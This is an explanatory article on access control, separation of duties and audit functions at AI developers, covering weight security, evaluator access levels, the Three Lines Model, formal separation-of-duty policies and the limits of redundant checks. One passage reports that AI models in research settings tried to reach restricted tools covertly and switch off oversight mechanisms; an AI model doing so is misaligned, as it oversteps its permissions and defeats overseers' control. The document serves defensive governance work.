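# Internal access control and separate audit functions in AI safety organisations

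## Who can see what inside an AI developer

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and offers them to the public or to other businesses. Internal access control is the rules and technical barriers a developer uses to control who may use a model, look inside it, change it or copy it, and who may read the records of how it behaved under test. A separate audit function is a team, apart from the people who build and run the models, that checks whether those rules are followed. Outside evaluators and government safety institutes, which get temporary access to models to test them, must make the same decisions on a smaller scale.

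Dividing such powers is an old idea from accounting. A bookkeeper who can both pay an invoice and edit the ledger can steal and then hide the theft, so firms give these jobs to different people. An engineer who can copy a model and delete the record of it poses the same kind of risk, as does a manager who can commission a safety test and rewrite its result. Each is a single point of failure, meaning one person, team, system or supplier whose failure defeats the whole safeguard.

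### What there is to guard

The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and try to train away any restraints the developer put in. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) wrote the standard study of how to protect weights for RAND, an American research institute. Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports 38 distinct routes of attack in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, with attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

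A developer also holds unreleased models, which can do harm if they are stolen or if the company's own staff misuse them. Some have had no refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down dangerous requests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call these "helpful-only" versions in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Testers want them because refusals hide what a model is able to do, but a malicious tester could ask one for help with a cyberattack.

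Training data is sensitive because it shows what a model may have learned and how the company chose its material, a method competitors would like to copy. Much of that know-how can't be protected by restricting access to a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes techniques that exist in code, documents and people's memories, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Raw chains of thought, the working text a model produces before its answer, are also sensitive because they may help an attacker get around the safeguards, but they help testers tell a refusal from a real lack of ability.

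The remaining items are records. Test plans contain the questions, the scoring rules and the score at which the company must act. A held-out test is one the developer keeps from the team that trains the model, so that nobody can tune the model to pass it. Audit results are everything an audit produces: raw transcripts, scores, findings and the final report. Transcripts can contain details about pathogens or a working method for defeating a safeguard, which is the usual reason for redaction, the removal of information from a report before others read it. The access log records who used which permission, on what, and when, and is probably the item a dishonest insider would most like to edit.

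### Who might misuse it or mishandle it

Much of a developer's security spending guards against the familiar threat of theft by outsiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes measures to stop attackers other than states from stealing the model weights. The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, reports more than 100 controls. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company time to notice an attempted theft.

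Employees are harder to guard against than outsiders because their access is legitimate. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition of insider risk from US government policy. Under that definition, an insider is someone with authorised access who does damage, on purpose or not. One of the paper's examples is Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who had proper administrative rights over the city's network and denied others control of parts of it.

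How far a developer promises to guard against such people depends on definitions that are easy to miss. The blog post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, which covered "basic" insider risk and put "sophisticated" insider risk out of scope for that security level. In that text "sophisticated" had nothing to do with skill. It meant anyone who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it for a limited time. A careless engineer with the right permissions fell outside the promise along with the spy. (Out of scope means that the standard did not claim to stop them, not that the company would have tolerated the loss.)

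Senior leaders have authority over colleagues as well as access to information. Robert Hanssen, another of the cases in Pistillo and colleagues, was a senior FBI official who passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state. In a company, the more common danger is that a leader requests something a junior colleague does not feel able to refuse. Suppliers can also have access, because developers rent computers and hire contractors to prepare data. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI stated in October 2023 that it did not distribute unreleased weights outside the company and its technology partner Microsoft.

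The newest insider is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks through software tools, using its own account permissions or a staff member's. The memorandum by Pistillo and colleagues is about government agencies, but its reasoning applies to AI developers at least as well. In research settings, models have tried to reach restricted tools covertly and to switch off the mechanisms that oversee them. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour in a contrived test does not prove that a model will do the same at work. They also note that most insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the rules may not cover AI agents.

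A developer has a few basic rules to guard against all of these. Least privilege means that each person holds only the permissions the job needs. For weights, RAND recommends cutting the number of people who may access them. Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no one person or team can both complete it and hide it. Multi-party authorisation requires two or more people to approve an action. Anthropic's *Frontier model security*, an older post, describes a strict form in which nobody has standing access to critical systems. Staff who need access ask a coworker for it, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time. Researchers have formally studied what such rules can guarantee. One clear limit is common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. For example, a stolen administrator password could open both the store of weights and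 the log.

### The ladder of model access

An access level is what a person or team may do with a model or record: query it, inspect its internals, change it, copy it, or read its test results. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide every such permission into the aspect of the model involved, the style of access, and the group that receives it. Access can differ by group alone. For example, Anthropic exempts vetted organisations from some of the filters that block dangerous answers, while other customers query the same model with every filter on. Kembery and colleagues criticise research for concentrating on public access and neglecting access for people inside the company.

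Charnock and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for outside evaluators, but its levels describe employees' access just as well. The lowest level is no access before release. The next is black-box access, which lets a tester send the model questions and read its answers. This level can include helpful-only versions, copies saved at various points in training, raw chains of thought, and the option to turn off the safety filters.

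Grey-box access gives a tester partial access to a model's internals. The tester can view some of the model's intermediate calculations (its activations), change how it picks words, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. They can also read the probabilities behind each answer. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score z, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities by the rule p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over all candidate tokens.

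Token probabilities help testers measure the risk of rare answers. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has a chance of 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 10 per cent, of ever seeing it. A grey-box tester can calculate the risk directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in that answer. Developers hesitate to share these probabilities because they also help outsiders work out the model's size and design.

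White-box access, the highest level, lets a tester view and alter all the activations and use the gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would change the output. The tester can also fine-tune the model towards a goal they choose and dismantle the safety filters. None of this requires a copy of the weights, because the developer can offer white-box tools through an interface on its own servers or in a room on its own premises. Copying the weights requires separate permission, though Charnock and colleagues note that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model.

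The ladder measures how deeply someone can inspect a model, not how dangerous that access is. A helpful-only version sits on the black-box rung, yet if misused it could do more harm than a page of probabilities from a model that refuses. Kembery and colleagues had already warned against spectrums like this, which suggest that benefits and risks rise evenly from one step to the next.

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of evaluator access, each combining model access, information and time. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They match these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations,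 but two outside bodies, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues think developers could provide AL2 now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model, though they relied on public information and private arrangements may have allowed more access.

### Reading the results is a separate permission

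Permission to test a model does not necessarily include permission to see what other tests found. Charnock and colleagues classify internal evaluation results as information rather than model access, and they describe three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, the developer makes claims about its results without supporting detail. At the middle level, it describes its methods, sample sizes and margins of error. At the highest level, it provides full reports and transcripts.

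In practice, an evaluator can have permission to use a model without permission to see the developer's findings about it. When METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated an OpenAI model, it received an attestation that the company's own results did not contradict METR's findings. Such an attestation has some value, but its reader cannot check it. Conversely, a director who must decide whether to release a model needs the findings but does not need a login to the model. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access does not make up for lack of another. They give the example of a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), which is very hard to find by queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the entire training set.

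### The Three Lines Model

An organisation needs people to decide who gets which permission, to question those decisions, and to check that they are enforced. The usual template for assigning these jobs is the Three Lines Model, set out in a 2020 position paper by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's global association. The first line is the managers and staff who deliver the product and own the risks that come with it. The second line is specialists, in security or compliance for example, who advise, monitor and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, a team inside the organisation but independent of management, which checks the controls and reports to the board.

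Internal audit is independent of management in specific ways. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive and meets that person without management in the room. The team has "unfettered access" to the people, resources and data that its work requires. It makes no management decisions and gives no assurance on anything it has recently run, so an auditor who built the permission system last year cannot certify it this year. The IIA says that second-line teams are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines. A safety team that a developer calls independent may therefore lack the independence of internal audit.

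According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, a new text replaced the position paper on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that the new text keeps the core structure and adds material on accountability and coordination. The case for applying the model to AI companies is fairly modest. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) observes that it is often unclear who is responsible for managing these risks, and suggests that assigning roles could expose gaps in coverage and help a board oversee management. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, set out a detailed design for the third line.

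### An invented developer

Larkmoor is a fictional AI developer with one model close to release. The table shows the standing permissions of five internal bodies and one outside evaluator. "Open" means that a team can use the item as its job requires, "part" means that it has limited or supervised access, and "closed" means that it has no access unless two people outside the team give special approval.

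| | Weights | Unreleased models | Versions without refusal training | Training data | Raw chains of thought | Test plans | Audit results | Access logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Part: its jobs load them; copying needs two approvals | Open: it builds them | Part: only the few who make them | Open: it prepares the data | Open: it needs them to find faults | Closed: it could tune the model to pass | Part: findings to fix, without test questions | Closed: they record its own acts |
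| Security | Closed: it guards the store, not the contents | Closed: its work needs no queries | Closed: high hazard, no need | Closed: it guards the store only | Part: those tied to an incident | Closed: no need | Part: findings on its own controls | Part: it can read, never edit |
| Safety evaluation | Part: it inspects internals through an interface, no copying | Open: it must test before release | Open: refusals hide ability | Part: searches for leaked test questions | Open: they separate refusal from inability | Open: it writes them | Part: its own scores, not audit's drafts | Closed: they record its own acts |
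| Internal audit | Closed: it checks the controls and needs no copy | Part: supervised repeats of some tests | Part: it watches a test, holds no login | Part: samples on request | Part: samples behind reported scores | Open: it checks that testers followed them | Open: it writes or reviews them | Part: it can read all, never edit |
| Board committee | Closed: it decides, it does not operate | Closed: it relies on reports | Closed: high hazard, no need | Closed: no decision turns on raw data | Closed: reports carry the excerpts that matter | Part: pass marks, not questions | Open: it must judge the release | Part: summaries of breaches |
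| Outside evaluator | Closed: tests run on Larkmoor's servers | Open: for the test period only | Open: for the test period only | Part: list of dangerous topics covered | Open: same need as the internal testers | Part: its own, not Larkmoor's held-out tests | Part: its own, then Larkmoor's once its own are final | Part: entries for its own accounts |

Larkmoor could defend most of these cells by least privilege alone, but a few involve trade-offs. Training engineers cannot see the test plans. This protects the held-out tests but slows the engineers down, because they learn that the model failed without seeing the questions it failed on. The evaluator sees Larkmoor's results only after finalising its own, so that the company's numbers do not influence its judgement. Some evaluators would object that they need those results early to decide where to look.

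Internal audit's right to unfettered access, as the IIA words it, covers the data that the work requires. Auditors need the logs to check whether anyone copied the weights, but they don't need a copy of the weights, so the table gives them little access. If they do need more, Larkmoor's board committee decides, not the team under audit. Gomez and colleagues would sometimes go further than the table and reserve the most sensitive material for internal auditors, or for the chief audit executive alone, while outside specialists work from validated answers. By contrast, some outside evaluators are embedded in a developer and have some of the access its employees have. Anthropic sorts these embedded evaluators into three tiers.

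The table deliberately has no row for the chief executive, because rank does not grant access at Larkmoor. A chief executive who wants to query the helpful-only version needs the same two approvals as anyone else. AI agents have no row either. Each agent has its own account, so that the log shows whether the agent or the person who started it acted, and that account has fewer permissions than the person's. A handful of security staff administer the single login system that all 48 cells depend on. Any one of them could grant all the access that the table denies, unless Larkmoor also requires a second person, from another team, to approve changes to permissions.

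## What separating duties guarantees in theory, and where added layers fail

A separation rule, such as requiring a second approver for changes to Larkmoor's permissions, sets the minimum number of people who must take part in an action. It does not ensure that they are honest, careful or independent of one another, and most failures of added layers start when one of these qualities is missing.

### Two keys for one lock

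The usual wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for shared computers. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the original page in *Principles*, a university lecture on computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder did not expect flawless systems. Testers had tried to break into many large general-purpose systems, and each time they had written programs that obtained information they had no right to see.

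Least privilege, which applies to programs as well as people, limits the damage from an accident. It also shortens investigations, because an auditor who suspects misuse of a privilege has to examine only the few programs that held it.

Multi-party authorisation derives from the principle of separation of privilege, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit this observation to Roger Needham in 1973, write that if different people, programs or organisations hold the two keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. Their examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

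Separating duties protects less well against deception than against bribery. Each keyholder must be bribed separately, but a single lie can deceive both if they read the same request. A forged ticket stating that the safety team needs a copy of the weights by tonight will look as convincing to the second keyholder as it did to the first. The guarantee holds only if each keyholder checks the facts independently.

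Other principles among the eight also affect how well a two-key rule works. Under fail-safe defaults, nobody has access until someone grants it. If the mechanism that grants access breaks, it refuses people who should get in, and they complain. If the mechanism instead admits everyone except those it is set to block, a failure lets in people who should be kept out, and perhaps nobody notices. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, and requires designers to be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time. If an engineer leaves the release team on Monday, but until Friday the system still relies on a stored record that she can approve releases, then for four days she holds an extra key that nobody has accounted for.

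Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Normal use doesn't reveal an unwanted way in, because ordinary users don't try improper routes, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line. Every added layer gives the inspector more to read, even when each check works.

### Certifying a procedure and running it

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the bookkeeper's rule of separating duties into computer security. Most earlier research had followed military thinking, which was mainly concerned with who may read a secret. Clark and Wilson instead looked at how businesses stop people from falsifying records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting held that October to discuss their paper.

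Clark and Wilson relied on two mechanisms. The first, the well-formed transaction, lets users change important data only through approved procedures that keep the records consistent with one another. The second is separation of duty, which they needed because a computer can verify that an invoice matches an order but not that the goods arrived. A business therefore gives the steps of a purchase to different people and relies on their reports agreeing.

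One of their rules controls access with triples of a user, a program and the data that the program may use on that user's behalf. This allows finer control than a list of who may open which file. For example, an AI developer could let a tester run an evaluation program on a model's weights without giving the tester any program that copies them.

Someone has to certify that each approved procedure does what it should. Clark and Wilson's most important rule for audit is that whoever certifies a procedure may not run it. If an engineer could both certify and run a script that turns raw test transcripts into a redacted report, they could approve a version that drops the worst results, then use it to produce the report for the board. Under the rule, someone else has to run the script, and that person may notice that the numbers look wrong. The IIA applies the same reasoning when it bars auditors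 from giving assurance about work they have recently run.

The rule can be hard to apply well in AI companies. The people who best understand a piece of training or evaluation code are usually the ones who run it every day, so a certifier who never uses it may understand it less well. A small team may also have nobody to spare for certification. Even where the rule is followed, it doesn't prevent collusion between two friends, one of whom certifies what the other runs.

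Practice was also more varied than the formal rules allowed. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. It followed a sensible, well-defined policy that included separation of duty, but it met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US government's criteria for trusted computer systems. A company that fails such a formal test may therefore still have a decent control, so an auditor has to ask what the control prevents.

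### Walls between competing clients

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalised a different kind of separation, which prevents one person from having certain combinations of information. In its example, a market analyst may not advise a company while holding inside knowledge of its competitor. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's rules on this had the force of law.

Brewer and Nash group all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A person may read at most one dataset in each class. A new analyst can open any dataset first, but her choice determines which others are closed to her. If she opens the files of Oil Company A, she can no longer open those of Oil Company B, though she can still open those of Bank A.

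The system therefore has to record everything each person has read, which a table of current permissions like Larkmoor's doesn't do. Brewer and Nash give the example of an analyst who falls ill, so management wants a colleague to take over the client. Whether the colleague can do so depends on whether she has ever read the rival's files, but the permissions table shows only whether she has access today.

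A firm that tests models for several AI developers is in the analyst's position, unless its clients forbid it to serve rivals at the same time. With three competing clients, it needs at least three analysts, because Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum is the number of datasets in the largest class. It may need more if analysts choose their own clients freely. In one of Brewer and Nash's examples, five analysts cover five car makers and all choose the same oil company as their second client, so none of them may open the other oil company's files.

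Rules on reading alone do not stop leaks. Suppose one analyst may read files on Oil Company A and Bank A, while another may read files on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's folder, the second can read them there, even though neither has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash prevent this with a rule that nobody may write to one company's dataset while able to read another company's undisguised information.

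That rule is severe. In *On the Chinese Wall Model*, Kessler (1992) pointed out that it lets a person write to only one object, and only early in the system's life. He proposed a version that allows more writing and adds walls as information moves. The idea has held up better than its original proof, which, according to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, contains a major flaw that Lin identified in the year it appeared.

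Brewer and Nash also let everyone read a pool of sanitised information, disguised so that readers can't tell which company it concerns. They admit that the disguise works only when there is enough data to prevent guessing, and they assume that there is. That assumption is shaky for an evaluator of frontier models, because there are so few developers that a model's size, release month and worst test result might identify the company.

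Their definition of a user has become more important with AI agents. Each wall covers a person and every program acting for them. If each program had its own wall, someone could read both oil companies' files by using two programs. An AI developer that gives every agent a separate account, as Larkmoor does, must still tie each account to the person who started the agent.

### Fewer than k people

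None of these older rules gives a general test for whether a list of permissions really separates a task. In 2007 Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, supplied one. Suppose a task needs n permissions, and the organisation wants at least k people to take part. They write the policy as

ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, with 1 < k ≤ n.

A set of permissions satisfies the policy if no group of k − 1 people, pooling everything they hold, has all n. In symbols, for every choice of k − 1 users u₁ to uₖ₋₁,

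perms(u₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

With k = 2, this is the familiar rule that nobody can do the whole job alone.

In this example, copying weights out of a company requires three permissions: to prepare the copy, to approve it, and to open the network route through which it leaves. The company chooses k = 2. Here are two ways to assign the permissions.

| | First assignment | Second assignment |
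|---|---|---|
| Ana | Prepare, open route | Prepare, open route |
| Ben | Approve | Approve |
| Chloe | Approve | Prepare, approve, open route |

The first assignment passes because nobody has all three permissions. The second fails because Chloe, who covers the night shift, has accumulated all three in case she might need them. Ana and Ben have the same permissions in both columns, so a reviewer who looked only at the day staff would find nothing wrong. The first assignment would fail a stricter policy with k = 3, since Ana and Ben together have all three permissions.

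An assignment of permissions can pass at k = 2 and still let someone approve their own request. Suppose Ana can prepare and approve, while Ben opens the route for any approved copy. No one holds all three permissions, so the policy is satisfied. But Ana can approve what she prepared, and Ben, who sees a valid approval, has no reason to refuse. Li and colleagues show the remedy in Clark and Wilson's example of buying goods, which has four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming the delivery and authorising payment. Requiring four different people might be excessive, so the policy requires three and bars whoever orders the goods from also authorising payment. For the weights, the company needs the extra rule ssod⟨{prepare, approve}, 2⟩. The first assignment in the table also passes this rule.

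Separation of duties can also fail when someone's permissions change partway through a task. Li and colleagues describe Bob, who places an order, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to pay. He pays for his own order without ever having held both permissions at once. The same could happen at an AI company if an engineer requested a copy of the model weights and moved to the approvals desk while the request was still open. The company can prevent this by cancelling open requests whenever someone changes jobs, or by recording who performed each step and stopping that person from performing another on the same copy. The second method, called dynamic separation of duty, lets staff swap jobs freely from one request to the next.

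Many access systems can stop a person from using two conflicting roles during one login session, but this does not force a second person to take part. Li and colleagues point out that the same person can finish the first step, log out, log in again under the other role and finish the second. The control still serves least privilege, because it limits how much power a session has.

Li and colleagues also assume that holding one permission never lets someone acquire another. Larkmoor's login administrators break that assumption, since anyone who can edit permissions can give themselves all the rest. A sound check has to count each administrator as holding all three permissions for the weights, so the policy fails. Every other separation rule at the company therefore depends on requiring a second approver for permission changes. An employee who controls an AI agent with its own account poses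 a similar problem. If the check counts accounts instead of people, that employee can satisfy k = 2 alone.

### How hard it is to check

Li and colleagues proved that checking such policies is coNP-complete. This means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Once someone has found a violation, it is easy to confirm by adding up the permissions of the k − 1 people involved. It is hard to show that no such group exists anywhere in the company.

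The proof links the problem to set covering, the classic question of whether a few sets from a large collection can together include every item on a list. Here the sets are people's permissions and the items are the steps of the task.

Despite this result, most companies can still check their rules when k is small. When k = 2, a program only has to look at each person in turn, which means 1,000 checks for a company with 1,000 staff. At k = 3 it has to check 499,500 pairs, which is still trivial for a computer. At k = 4 there are about 166 million groups of three, and at k = 5 about 41 billion groups of four. Few tasks at an AI developer need five people, so a company can't plausibly cite the theorem as an excuse for not checking its two-person rules.

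Large organisations usually bundle permissions into roles, such as release manager, and then declare certain pairs of roles mutually exclusive, so that nobody may hold both. Verifying that staff obey these rules is easy, but verifying that the rules achieve the policy is coNP-complete too, even in the simplest version, where each rule bars one pair of roles and k is 2. This is because several roles can carry the same permission, so there are many possible ways to collect the full set of permissions.

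Suppose a company lets builders prepare copies, release managers approve them, and network staff open routes. It bars anyone from being both a builder and a release manager, so no one has all three permissions. Later, someone adds the approval permission to the network role so that an absent manager doesn't hold up a release. Anyone who is both a builder and on the network staff now has all three permissions without breaking the rule. Li and colleagues warn that exclusion rules can stay in force after a change in roles has made them useless.

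The paper shows how to translate the problem into a form that existing logic-solving software handles well on real cases. Confirming that no roles conflict does not test the policy itself, so an auditor should also test the policy using the permissions people actually hold, and repeat the test whenever a role changes.

### What a second check is worth

Formal rules specify how many people must be involved, but not how often those people make mistakes. Suppose one reviewer misses 10 per cent of improper requests. If a second reviewer independently misses 10 per cent, both will miss 1 per cent of them (0.1 × 0.1). A third reviewer with the same independent error rate would reduce that to 0.1 per cent.

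The benefit of adding reviewers depends almost entirely on their errors being independent. Two reviewers who read the same forged ticket, trust the same login system or answer to the same impatient manager will tend to miss the same improper requests. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of improper requests, and a fifth of those misses come from a shared cause. Then 2 per cent of improper requests get past everyone, however many reviewers there are, and each reviewer separately misses another 8 per cent. Two reviewers together miss about 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or 2.64 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent. Three still miss about 2.05 per cent.

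In general, if each check misses a share q of violations and a fraction β of those misses has a common cause, n checks together miss approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

The table uses q = 10 per cent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks | Three checks | Four checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| A tenth | 1.81% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| A fifth | 2.64% | 2.05% | 2.004% |

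A company with two checks and a shared fraction of one fifth can reduce misses more by separating the checks than by adding a third. Halving the shared fraction lowers the combined miss rate to 1.81 per cent, while adding a third reviewer with the same weaknesses lowers it only to 2.05 per cent and costs another salary. To separate the checks, the company could have the second approver phone the team named on the ticket, or use a login system that the first approver's administrators don't control.

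The figures are invented, and a company would struggle to measure its own shared fraction because it never hears about the requests that fool everyone. The figures probably also overstate the protection. The formula treats violations as random, whereas an insider who knows the process will look for a request in the shared 2 per cent that fools everyone.

### The price in delay

Every required approval also holds up legitimate work when the approver is away. If two approvers are each available 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both are available about 90 per cent of the time (0.95²), so roughly one request in ten has to wait. Requiring a third approver with the same availability lowers the figure to about 86 per cent.

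Naming three approvers and requiring any two fixes most of this. The chance that at least two are available is 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³, or about 99 per cent. Fewer than one request in a hundred waits. (A public holiday or a network failure would remove all three together, so shared causes spoil this sum as well.)

The arrangement is faster but somewhat less safe. Three pairs of people could now misuse it, where before only one could. Requesters can also try all three approvers when they need only two to accept. If each approver independently accepts 10 per cent of improper requests, two named approvers will both accept 1 per cent, but at least two out of three will accept 2.8 per cent. A company can remove most of that advantage by letting one refusal block a request until someone senior has reviewed it.

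Delay also leads staff to look for ways around the rule. Those who wait a day for a signature will ask for standing access, or for an emergency route that skips the second approver. If the company agrees, the approval rule remains official policy, but the actual work bypasses it. So a slower rule is not always safer, and two-of-three may protect the weights better in practice than two-of-two, despite its higher figure for mistakes.

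### When more guards make things worse

The calculations so far assume that adding a second reviewer leaves the first as careful as before. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubted that this holds for guards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed more security staff to its nuclear facilities, and experts urged Congress to add still more. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) recounts this response and warns that such additions could backfire.

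Sagan gave three reasons why added layers can fail. First, an added guard may introduce a common-mode error, his term for a common-cause failure. The worst example is a guard who is working for the attackers. The second reason is social shirking, in which people relax because they believe others are watching. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation takes greater risks because it feels safer. For example, a developer confident in its three approval layers might give twice as many people access to the model weights. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) endorsed Sagan's paper and added that experts as well as amateurs often weaken the systems they try to protect.

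*Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) describes how people can shirk a check without being lazy. Two pilots were supposed to confirm the identity of some helicopters independently. The second could not get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had made the identification, so at most one of the two checks took place. Two approvers who each see the other's name on a request can easily make the same assumption.

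Sagan's point about insiders depends on what the extra person can do. Suppose one employee in a hundred would misuse access, and employees differ independently. If each of five administrators can copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one would do so is about 5 per cent. With 20 administrators it is 18 per cent. If copying takes two of them, the chance that the group contains at least two willing people is 0.1 per cent for five and 1.7 per cent for 20. Requiring more people to agree therefore reduces the risk that grows quickly when more people can act alone, although a larger pool of administrators is still riskier than a small one.

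Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added further reasons for concern. Managers might cover new posts by making existing guards work longer hours, leaving them tired. Hurried recruitment might weaken background checks, which raises the chance of hiring an insider, and companies worried about profits might hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all of this was happening at some American nuclear power plants.

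Bunn objected to the numbers, though. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so it reaches zero with six guards. Bunn instead assumed that each new guard reduces the others to 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness, or to 95 per cent in a milder version. He also tried a model in which a lone guard is 10 per cent effective and each addition makes everyone 1.2 times as effective, until the force reaches ten. If a force of n guards fails only when every guard fails, and each is effective with probability e, the force is effective with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. This formula gives the following results.

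| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 | Bunn: start at 10%, multiply by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% | 53% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |

In Sagan's model, a guard force is most effective with two guards, and its effectiveness falls sharply as more are added. In the milder versions, extra guards either help or do little harm. Bunn found the multiplicative version more plausible because many facilities around the world use large forces, and their operators evidently don't believe that guards become worthless once there are six. But he had no data to settle the question, and he thought the effect of adding guards might differ between sites and cultures.

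He also saw ways that having more guards improves each guard's work. Some guards at American plants expected to be hopelessly outgunned in an attack and said they would probably run. A force that expected to win would be more likely to stay. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and Bunn notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers is a disaster, while one among 20 probably makes little difference. This last argument does not carry over to model weights, because an insider can copy a file without fighting anyone, however many honest colleagues are on duty.

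Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replied to Sagan that redundancy of this kind has little relevance to nuclear security, and recommended starting from the risks of the particular threat. Bunn made the related point that a force that is excellent against three attackers may be hopeless against ten, so a single percentage for effectiveness is incomplete unless it specifies the attackers. For a developer, a second approver who reliably catches careless requests may be useless against a well-prepared spy.

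Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation that added guards to a simple security system. Common-mode error made the system backfire and shirking made that effect worse, but overcompensation did not cause backfiring. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so this supports Sagan's logic more than his prediction about real guards. At a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan recalled that his exchange with Bunn had made both men realise how little good empirical work on insider threats existed.

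The earlier arithmetic shows roughly how much shirking a developer can tolerate. If the shared fraction of misses stays at a fifth and one reviewer alone misses 10 per cent, adding a second reviewer helps unless shirking raises each reviewer's miss rate to about 27 per cent, which would be a remarkable increase. The gain from adding a fourth reviewer to three is so small that a rise in each person's miss rate from 10 to 10.3 per cent cancels it. Sagan's warning is therefore a much stronger argument against a fourth check than against a second.

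Bunn wanted data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into a site. A common computer model of such attacks predicted that more guards always help, but it left out the effects that Sagan described. Bunn suggested that teams independent of the guards design the exercises, since guards are unlikely to look hard for their own shirking. A developer could run a similar test more cheaply by sending improper access requests to single approvers, pairs and groups of three, and counting how many each approves.

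### Collusion

No separation rule can stop a large enough group of people who agree to break it together. The number k is the size of the smallest group that can succeed, so a policy with k = 2 stops any one person but permits any two who hold the right permissions between them. Li and colleagues quote Sandhu and Jajodia's older description of the principle, in which the chain of events cannot take effect unless the participants collude.

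Raising that number still helps, because a dishonest engineer who needs a partner has to approach a colleague, who may report it. But the protection depends heavily on who picks the partner. Suppose there are 20 eligible approvers, each with a 1 per cent chance of being willing to go along with a theft. If the engineer can choose the approver, and knows the others well enough to tell who is willing, the chance of finding at least one willing partner is again 18 per cent. If the company assigns the approver at random and does not allow a second try, the chance is 1 per cent.

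Colleagues are less independent than assumed in these figures. They share friends, grievances and political loyalties, and a manager who wants something improper can pressure both approvers at once. The junior approver may not think of complying as collusion. An approver from another reporting line is harder to pressure, but for the same reason is more likely to refuse a request that is merely inconvenient.

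Walls between clients have a similar limit. Brewer and Nash assume that a person knows only what they have read on the computer, but two analysts on opposite sides of the wall can talk over lunch without the system recording it. This matters more for training techniques, which RAND found can leak in a short conversation, than for weights, which are too large to pass on by word of mouth.

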